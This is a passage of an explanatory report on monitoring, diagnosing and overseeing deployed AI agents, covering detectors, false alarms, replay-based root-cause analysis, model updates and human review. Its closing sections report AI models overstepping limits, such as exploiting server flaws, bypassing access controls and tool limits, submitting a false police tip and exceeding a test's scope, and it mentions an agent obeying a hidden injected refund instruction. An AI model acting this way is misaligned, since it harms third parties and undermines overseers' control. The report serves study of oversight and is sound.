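A judge can even detect a problem without anyone being alerted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automatic quality gate with human review of an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for such faults, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". In any case, the gate did not use the judge's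 scores and reacted only if the agent failed to reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

### Disagreement between runs

As noted earlier, the retailer can treat disagreement between repeated runs as a warning even when it doesn't know the correct figure.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether disagreement among an agent's repeated runs predicts that its most common answer is wrong. Agents built on four models each answered 200 questions ten times, and the questions required facts from several documents. The AUROC was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Claude, this means that about 62% of the time, a question it got wrong would show more disagreement than one it got right. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mehta reports whichever measure of disagreement worked best for each model.

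Disagreement still predicted errors better than the agents' stated confidence did. On 100 of the questions, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for three of the models, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, about as good as guessing.

Much of the link between errors and disagreement across runs comes from difficulty, since hard questions produce more of both. For Claude, the link between consistent behavior and accuracy disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. This result matters more for explaining errors than for catching them, because a team also wants to know which tasks are hard.

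Mehta also tested accepting an answer only if three runs agree. With GPT-5, the three runs agreed on 55% of questions, and 88% of those answers were correct, compared with 80% for a single run. For 1,000 questions, a single run would give about 204 wrong answers. This rule would accept 66 wrong answers and send 448 questions to a person. A single run would have answered about 310 of those 448 correctly, so the rule takes a lot of people's time as well as computing.

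The gain was similar for Claude and larger for Llama. For Gemini, agreement raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agents behaved almost identically from run to run and were mostly wrong. Comparing runs cannot expose these errors. Some of the answers, however, were correct and were marked wrong only because their wording differed from the answer key.

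### Warnings during a run

The methods described so far assess a run after it ends. A runtime monitor checks the agent during the run, so it could stop a bad run before the agent sends a report or uses up its whole budget. Dubey built one that learns only from successful runs. At each step, it records measurements such as the content of the output, which tool the agent used and whether the tool returned an error. It predicts the next step's measurements from the earlier ones and calculates how far the prediction error exceeds its normal level.

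One odd step proves little, so the monitor adds up the excess over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ).

Here z_t is the excess at step t, in units of its normal variation, and κ is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. If κ is 0.5, a step with an excess of 1.5 adds 1 to the total, and five such steps in a row raise it from 0 to 5. Ordinary steps lower it towards zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that few successful runs reach.

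Dubey's full collection contains 2,823 runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the runs that had inspired the two fixed rules, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 correct runs (17%). The two rules together caught 96% of failures and flagged no correct runs.

The monitor's success depended on the type of failure. Across nine sets of runs, it caught 48% to 100% of the cases in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which a tool returned the wrong document. An LLM judge caught 55% of all failures and flagged 5% of correct runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted away from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted content in the agent's context. The monitor caught all the cases with corrupted content.

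When Dubey calibrated such a monitor on runs of one model and applied it to another, it flagged 75% of the successful runs. A team would therefore have to collect new successful runs to recalibrate the monitor after every change of model. There is also often little time to warn anyone. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the monitor caught fewer than 5% at its normal threshold.

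A warning that comes in time can lead to a repair. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that the fixed rules had flagged and reran each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Rerunning alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45%, and also giving it the recalculated values did no better (36%). The most successful prompt raised the share of all 120 tasks done correctly from 52% to 73%. The agents were small models on simple tasks, so a stronger agent might have less to gain.

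### Long runs and search loops

Some teams look for simpler signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent averaged 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But among agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed. A long run is partly a sign of a hard task, and extra steps can be useful work. The revenue agent does one task every week, so neither comparison shows whether its longer runs are worse.

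Loops are only slightly more informative. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) searched 2,500 coding runs for stretches of at least ten searches or file reads without an edit or a test. Such loops appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. Of the runs with such a loop, 34% failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Shu and colleagues recommend using these patterns to decide where to look rather than to predict failure.

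Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that much of the reported success of failure detectors comes from such regularities. Before buying a detector, a team should check that it does better than a count of steps.

### How many alarms are false

A detector that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a day and 2% of them fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs would catch 16 of the 20 failures and flag 98 of the 980 good runs, so only 14% of its alarms would be real.

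In general, if a share p of runs fails, and the detector flags a share d of the failures and a share f of the good runs, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

If 20% of the runs had failed, the same detector would have raised 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alarms would have been real. A detector can therefore look much better on benchmarks, where agents often fail, than in daily use. With 2% of runs failing, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 10% to 1.6% for half of the alarms to be real.

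The table applies the measured rates from this section to the same 1,000 runs with 20 failures.

| Detector | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (Dubey, new runs) | 93% | 0% (could be up to 5%) | 19 | 0 (up to 46) |
| Text classifier (Advani) | 72% | 5% | 14 | 53 |
| LLM judge (Dubey) | 55% | 5% | 11 | 51 |
| Runtime monitor (Dubey) | 54% | 17% | 11 | 171 |
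| Any disagreement in three GPT-5 runs (Mehta) | 68% | 39% | 14 | 381 |
| Search loop (Shu and colleagues) | 56% | 41% | 11 | 403 |

The rates come from different tasks and kinds of failure, so the table doesn't rank the detectors. It does show how much false alarms matter. The detectors differ by less than a factor of two in the failures they catch, but by hundreds in the good runs they flag.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor to rank runs for review when failures are rare. The company could read the 20 most suspicious runs each day instead of all 114 that raised an alarm, which also keeps the reviewers' workload predictable.

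The company could also pass each alarm to a second detector. If that one also catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of good runs and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 13 true and 10 false alarms remain, but the company misses seven failures instead of four.

Such calculations are reliable only if the rates they use are accurate. Dubey simulated a system that called an LLM judge only when the monitor flagged a possible failure. When Dubey assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures, the system caught 82% as many as a judge that checked every step. With the judge's measured rates, this fell to 43%.

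### Breaking the system on purpose

When a check cannot detect failures, the system can appear never to fail. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's checks had for months been running an empty command, which always passes, because the program that ran them was looking for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this only by deliberately causing a failure that a new check should have detected and seeing the check pass.

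For every new check, Wu now introduces the fault, confirms that the alarm fires, and undoes the fault. In the follow-up study, Wu also switched off one rule at a time and confirmed that the failure it was meant to catch got through. If something else still catches the failure, the test has not shown that the rule does anything.

Testing an alert requires causing the fault in the system itself, not just simulating the alert's input. One of Wu's alerts was supposed to report that no language model was available, but it searched for a message that the assistant had never written. The alert had passed its test because the test supplied the invented message.

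The retailer could reuse its fault-injection tests, such as the table that is missing its last day, to confirm that a warning reaches the analyst on duty. It should also run each check on undamaged data, because a check that flags everything would pass the fault-injection tests. If a check uses a language model, the team has to repeat both kinds of test, because the results may differ between runs.

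New alarms also need a trial period in which they notify nobody. On its first day of live data, Wu's output-reading program misclassified a repeated star rating as filler text, which would have caused a false alarm every day. Wu fixed the error before switching the alarms on. Even so, the program had ten silent failures during the study. It once reported that a complete document had been cut off, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. On the day Wu switched the alarms on, the program's reports wrongly stated that its verdicts now affected the assistant's quality scores.

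Deliberate faults can only test for problems someone has already imagined, so Wu has kept the weekly reading session but now spends less of it on familiar faults and more on anything that looks new.

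## Finding the cause and coping with model changes

Once someone has confirmed that an alarm is real, the team has to work out why the run failed. In an ordinary program, the cause is usually a faulty line of code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* that an agent can fail without one, because the failure can come from the model, the harness, a tool or the way they interact.

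Suppose the revenue agent has again counted refunded orders as sales. At least five parts of the system could be responsible:

| Part | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt does not mention refunds |
| Model | The model overlooks the refund rule in some runs |
| Harness | The harness drops the rule when it shortens a long conversation |
| Tools | The query tool returns only the first 1,000 refunds |
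| Environment | A colleague's notes on the database call the gross sales column "revenue" |

The wrong report could look much the same in all five cases, but each needs a different repair.

An agent's failure can come from missing access to evidence as well as from the model. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code diagnosed eight incidents in a company's live messaging system. In five of them, the cause depended on interactions between concurrent processes, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong every time. In each of these five, it lacked access to something in the live system, such as a view of which process was blocking which. A stronger model with the same access would have lacked that evidence too. The agent also made a reasoning error in four of the five. Pinto directed the agent as part of the job and could not rerun the incidents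 with better access, so the study does not show how many errors access would have prevented.

### Rerunning from the middle of a failed run

An agent often decides on a harmful action before the step that does the damage. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then carries out that decision by calling the refund tool.

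Shah looks for the decision that caused a failure by restoring the state just before a step, letting the agent choose again, and continuing the run to the end. Shah repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes.

The retailer's team could do the same if it had saved the trajectory, a snapshot of the database, and the versions of the model, prompt and harness. Suppose it restarts the faulty run 20 times from each of four points, keeping everything before that point unchanged:

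| Restart just before the agent | Wrong reports in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| Lists the tables | 4 |
| Opens the colleague's notes | 5 |
| Writes the query | 16 |
| Writes the report | 20 |

The failure rate rises from 25% to 80% once the agent has read the notes, so the notes are the most likely cause. The report is always wrong after the query has run.

Early steps can be misleading in such a table, because rerunning from an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later decision. So Shah looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. Here that step is the query, where four of the 20 reruns avoided the error. It was the agent's last chance to recover, but it isn't necessarily the best place to make a repair.

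Next, the team changes one component and reruns from the same point. It could replace a tool's reply, edit the context, force a particular action or switch to another model. Suppose the team restarts just before the query with corrected notes, and the number of wrong reports falls from 16 out of 20 to three. That is strong evidence that the notes matter. If a stronger model with the old notes still gets 12 out of 20 reports wrong, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

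The right comparison for a repaired run is a rerun in which nothing has changed, not the original failure. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without that comparison, a team could credit a useless repair with fixing more than a quarter of the failed runs.

Some failures need two causes. Suppose the report is wrong only if the notes are outdated and the agent also skips its check against the accounts. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing each alone would attribute the whole failure to both. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Two equally necessary causes get half each. In one such simulated case, the method assigned 0.44 and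 0.45 of the failure to the two causes and almost nothing to an irrelevant step. Shah validated the method only on simulated cases. To prevent the failure, the retailer can make whichever repair is easier.

Replaying a run can also cause new harm if the tools act on live systems. For example, testing a refund agent 20 times could issue 20 refunds. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and a team should direct reruns to copies of its live systems.

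When an agent fails non-deterministically, investigators can compare the failed run with successful runs of the same task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, had language models compare the most similar successful and failed attempts at 43 coding tasks. One model found a point where two comparable runs took different, reasonable actions in 26 tasks and another did in 31, but they agreed on only 20. Such a difference may not have caused the failure, but it gives the team a good place to restart.

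### Can a model find the failing step?

Long trajectories take time to read, so researchers have tried having language models read them. An early step was MAST, a 2025 taxonomy that sorts 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty checks of the result. Roig found four recurring patterns in how single agents failed: they acted before checking (by guessing a table's columns, for example), substituted something similar for a missing item, got distracted by irrelevant data, and broke down on demanding tasks.

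Such categories help a team count its failures but do not show where a particular run went wrong. Another 2025 project, Who&When, collected failed multi-agent runs and marked the step responsible for each failure. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the first methods identified the correct step in about 26% of runs in one set and 9% in the other.

Newer models are better at finding the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5. The models found the correct step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which average 29. The long-run figures appear to come from only 28 runs, so one answer changes a score by almost four points. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026)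 reports that choosing a step at random is right about 12% of the time on the short runs.

Methods designed to find the cause of a failure can help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant parts of the record raised one method's accuracy by 8 points, to 50%. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a structured analysis found the right step in 28% to 31% of failures, compared with 2% to 4% for a plain LLM judge. But *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can disagree about the type of failure even when they receive identical information.

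These scores depend on the labels as well as the models. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer service runs and looked for an action that made the correct outcome impossible. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. Most of the other failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the job. The label for an omission marks where the agent stopped, which is usually near the end of the run. In their tests, a rule that always chose the last step therefore matched 67% to 96% of the labels.

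Canale and Soulis avoid labels by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a successful repair. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where small models handled jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Thirteen models each read every failed run and proposed a different action for one step. For each proposal, the researchers replaced the action and let the original agent finish the run five times. From the success rate of those runs, they subtracted the success rate of five runs that kept the agent's own action.

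Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32 points. The test was too small to show reliably that any of the 13 models was better than another. There were five failures that none of the models could repair.

In one run, the agent sent the customer an incomplete email. When it kept that email, it succeeded in one of five continuations. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five. Another model changed a refund amount one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original amount.

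A team should also ask for more than one diagnosis of each failure. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same failures, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

The 62 failures were systematic by design, because a repair is easiest to measure when the agent otherwise almost always fails. The researchers also looked for systematic failures in a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts they found only three failures that recurred, and when they reran those three tasks unchanged, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A good agent's remaining failures may therefore have no single step to correct, in which case a team has to look for changes that lower the failure rate over many runs.

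### What builders of coding agents report

Lyu and colleagues give the fullest account of how teams deal with these problems. Between February and May 2026, they interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations for 60 to 75 minutes each. All the interviewees build agents for software engineering, and 15 work at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed 80 builders, 55 of whom they recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies survey participants.

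Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good, which was the most common complaint about evaluation. Existing tests can reject valid solutions because they encode an outdated standard, and they seldom measure qualities such as how easy the code is to maintain. Public benchmarks lose their value as developers optimize for them, and one interviewee said this happens within about three months.

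Test results also vary from run to run. One interviewee ran the same version of an agent twice, got different scores, and could not tell whether a failure came from chance or a flaw in the harness. A regression test is supposed to show whether a change has broken something that used to work, but the interviewee said that in this case "the regression test itself is broken." Repeated runs would help, but the interviewee said that repeating the test for every code change would cost too much.

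A provider can also update the model when the team hasn't changed anything. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything", adapting an older saying among machine learning engineers that changing anything changes everything. Interviewees described updates that made a whole system better or worse. One had switched to a smaller model that suited a task, but had to switch again a few days later because an update had made the larger model better.

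Even a better model can cause problems. Teams add rules and fallbacks to the harness to make up for a model's weaknesses, and one interviewee said these became "shackles" once the model got stronger. If the revenue agent's harness makes it fetch one table at a time because an older model mixed them up, a newer model may be unable to write a simple query that joins two tables.

Finding a cause is also harder when nobody understands the code. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said agents had sped up their own coding, and none reported a slowdown. But one said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and people had started to give up reading them. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. Lyu and colleagues call this comprehension debt, meaning that a team knowingly accepts working code before anyone can explain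 or safely change it.

The survey asked respondents how effective they considered 12 practices:

| Practice | Rated effective |
|---|---|
| Turn recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions | 83.8% |
| Have the agent pause and ask a person when knowledge is missing | 83.5% |
| Enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt | 80.8% |
| Test in layers and keep updating the tests | 78.2% |
| Control the cost of evaluation, for example by testing a representative subset | 75.3% |
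| Decide how to check the result before assigning the task | 75.0% |
| Give the agent context gradually, as it needs it | 73.1% |
| Use outcomes in production to judge the agent | 70.5% |
| Separate lasting parts of the harness from those that only compensate for a weak model | 67.9% |
| Keep what is needed to regenerate the code, rather than preserving the code itself | 67.1% |
| Treat the volume of code as a warning sign, not a target | 65.8% |
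| Let AI maintain code that people do not understand | 53.9% |

With about 80 answers, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. Letting AI maintain the code clearly has the weakest support, perhaps because it leaves the debt in place and makes the team more dependent on the agent.

The ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether teams that followed a practice had fewer failures. Lyu and colleagues note that people who build these agents may describe their own work too favorably, and that the experience of large technology companies may not carry over to smaller firms. The 18 of 20 people were those who raised the problem in conversation, and the other two did not necessarily disagree.

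### Faults on the provider's side

A change in model behavior can be hard to diagnose even for the provider, as it was when three overlapping infrastructure bugs led to complaints about Anthropic's models in August 2025.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it.

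A separate configuration error, introduced on August 25, occasionally made a model choose tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips. For certain batch sizes and model settings, it sometimes made the software that selects likely tokens return completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

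The symptoms differed by platform, and sticky routing gave some users repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

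A customer would have had little chance of detecting the early problem. Suppose an agent makes one request per run, normally succeeds 80% of the time, and fails whenever its request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its success rate falls to 79.4%, and the customer would need about 62,000 runs before the change and as many after it to detect the drop reliably. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, about 180 runs before and 180 after would be enough.

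The three harness faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced the memory bug on March 26, and limited the length of Claude Code's messages on April 16.

Each change had passed some testing. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it affected only sessions that users resumed after a long break. The new length limit caused no decline in several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic noticed the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

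The company published its explanation about seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that users had meanwhile assumed the problem was on their side, and that developers need a signal during an incident, not just an explanation afterwards. So a team that relies on an outside model should have its own way to detect problems.

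### Introducing a new model

Pinning means requesting an exact model version instead of whichever one the provider currently recommends. It prevents unannounced upgrades and lets the team choose when to switch. But a pinned version can still run on faulty servers, and the provider will eventually retire it. Recording the versions of the harness, prompt and tools with every run also lets the team check whether failures began with a particular change.

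The team can detect changes it did not make by running the unchanged agent on the same tasks at regular intervals. A small set of tasks will reveal only a large decline, but it can show that a sudden problem extends beyond one unlucky run.

The set should include past failures, each with its original prompt, a snapshot of the data and a check for the correct result. Results on these tasks can mislead because the team chose the tasks after they had failed. Suppose the retailer collects 50 failures on tasks where the agent fails 20% of the time. If the team reruns the unchanged agent, it will pass about 40 of them, so a new model that also passes 40 has shown no improvement. The team has to run both versions several times and include tasks that the old version handles well, since the new one may fail on those.

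A staged rollout limits the harm if these tests miss something. For several Mondays, the retailer could run the old and new versions of the revenue agent on the same snapshot, send out only the old version's report, and investigate any difference. If an agent handles thousands of requests, its operator could then send a small share of them to the new version and gradually increase that share. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

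When the model changes, the team can also remove old rules that are no longer needed. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees expected context management and fast checks of the agent's work to remain useful, but thought a new model could replace more superficial parts of the harness. The team can test each rule by running the agent with and without it, except for limits that guard against rare disasters, such as the ban on deleting backups.

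Removing a rule can expose a problem it was hiding. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. The following August, its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the compiler bug. Rules can also interact, as the length limit in Claude Code did with other changes to the prompt, so testing one rule at a time may miss a harmful combination. The team should test the whole slimmed-down harness before releasing it and keep the old one ready to restore.

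## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Some wrong results will reach a person however well a team tests, limits and monitors its agent, and that person is the last chance to catch them. Human oversight is a person's ability to review, correct, stop or refuse what an agent does. Companies rely on it heavily. In the survey of deployed agents described earlier, 74% of respondents had people evaluate the outputs, and 68% let the agent take at most about ten steps before a person intervened.

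### The case against relying on reviewers, and the reply

A reviewer who approves one run of an agent learns little about whether the next run will succeed. If an agent that writes a weekly revenue report has an independent 80% chance of getting it right each week, a correct report this Monday leaves next Monday's chance at 80%.

Reviewers also become less alert when failures are rare, because they seldom find anything wrong. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those, she finds about one error in every 71 outputs. At five minutes per output, she reads for about six hours to find each error.

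The errors that human reviewers miss tend to look like good work. Pan and colleagues' paper on reliability engineering mentions a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently written by AI. In the experiment on disputed questions, reviewers with statistical training passed most of the analyses that reached opposing conclusions, though those conclusions, unlike the fabricated references, could be defended.

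One argument for human oversight is that people remain the best detectors of errors that no check anticipated. A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's assistant, often because something looked odd. A fixed rule can catch only the faults someone thought of in advance, while a finance manager who knows the business can notice an unexpected number.

Both arguments can be right, because people may find more of the unforeseen errors than any program does and still miss many of them. How many they miss probably depends on how much they have to read and how often they find an error.

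### How users of Claude Code supervise it

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude Code starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

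Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten, and they may attempt harder work. The product also required manual approval by default, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked.

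Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught an error. Claude classified their reasons and found that in 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't report how many errors users let through.

Among customers' agents, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks.

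Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. A rate that high is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Judging whether users are paying attention requires the share of harmful requests they refuse, which an approval log does not contain.

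To measure what share of faulty reports a reviewer catches, a team can plant some in her queue. If it plants 100 over several months and she rejects 70 of them, her detection rate for such faults is probably between 60% and 78%. The team has to remove any planted report she accepts before someone acts on it. The measured rate will be somewhat too high if she knows about the test, or if the planted faults are all of kinds the team already understands.

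### What a day of review costs

If a company's agent produces 200 outputs a day, reading each for five minutes takes 16.7 hours, which is more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. At a 2% error rate, four of those outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would miss an average of 1.2 a day, or 300 over 250 working days.

Having a second person read every output would double the review hours. It would cut missed errors to 0.36 a day only if the two readers missed errors independently. Plausible errors are likely to fool both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

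A better agent might help less than expected, because reviewers who find fewer errors may become less careful. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, or from four errors a day to two, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 40%. They would still miss 1.2 errors a day, the same as before the upgrade. The 40% is invented, but the example shows why a company should keep measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch after it upgrades its agent.

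The effort of checking matters to users, too. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category included hallucinations, inaccuracies and the burden of verifying a model's output.

### Steps, results, samples and alarms

The company could instead have its reviewers approve every step. If each run has 30 steps, that means 6,000 decisions a day, and the same 16.7 hours would allow ten seconds for each. Unlike later review, step-by-step approval can stop an irreversible action before it happens. But an error may not be visible in any single step. A query that adds up gross sales, for example, looks normal to a reviewer who has ten seconds and does not have the refund rule in mind.

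The table compares four other arrangements. It assumes that a reader catches 70% of the errors she reads, and that an automatic detector flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, as in the earlier false-alarm example.

| What people read | Outputs a day | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 200 | 16.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| A random 10% | 20 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
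| Only results that raise an alarm | 23 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Alarms, plus 20 random others | 43 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Reviewers who read only what the detector flags catch four fifths as many errors as those who read everything, in about a ninth of the time. These results depend on the detector, because these reviewers never see the kinds of error it fails to flag.

The random sample catches few individual errors, as the table shows, but the company can use it to estimate the error rate among outputs that nobody reads. Over 50 days, a reader of 20 outputs a day would find about 14 errors in 1,000, and dividing that rate by her 70% detection rate gives the true error rate of 2%. Sampling also exposes faults that the detector misses. If a model update introduced a new fault into 10% of the unflagged outputs, a reader checking 20 of them at random each day would have a 77% chance of finding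 at least one case on the first day and a 95% chance within two days.

It is sensible for reviewers to read the alarms to catch errors, and a random sample of runs to check the alarms. A person or an enforced rule still needs to decide beforehand whether to allow actions that nobody can undo.

An alarm is most useful if it also stops the agent, because the person it alerts can then investigate without having to react within seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to leave its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

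At a large enough scale, people can't review even the transcripts that an automatic scan flags. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that after several Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, it searched its records for similar cases. An automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, a person would have needed more than 380 years of full-time work to review them.

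The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across that set while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group. People chose which records to search, and the reviewing model could not correct that choice.

### The false police tip

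Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes actions that Claude models took on real websites. In various cases, the models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access control, or got around a limit on their web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

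Unread output can go unnoticed for a long time, as one case shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip through the police form on that page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

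Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police department had not known about the tip until then, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and called the delay "unacceptable". The tip site's records listed the tip as spam and it never went to investigators, so the spam label had contained the harm well before Anthropic discovered the tip.

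This failure was silent because the form accepted the text and the task appeared complete. A person who read that trajectory would probably have seen the problem at once, but it was one of many.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others, and it is moving internal agents to centrally managed, contained infrastructure. It is also changing its training, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough.

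The company also built tooling that blocked every case in the report when tested. Like the checks Wu added after each incident, this tooling offers good evidence that the same failures will not recur, but weaker evidence that it will block new ones. Cutting off internet access protects against both kinds, as long as the cut-off works, because nobody has to recognize the next bad action in advance.

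Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but argued that it shows the need for independent verification. The incident partly supports that argument, because the police learned of the tip only when the company that caused it told them.

### Random or directed?

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such a failure is directed, because the wrong action serves an aim, even if only to finish the job. A failure is random when it serves no aim, as when the revenue agent happens to pick the wrong column. Anthropic treats the police tip as an exception. It believes Claude was only producing example content, but says this view may change.

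Directed failures may occur in only some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access and without the safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. If each run carried the same independent risk, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no such action.

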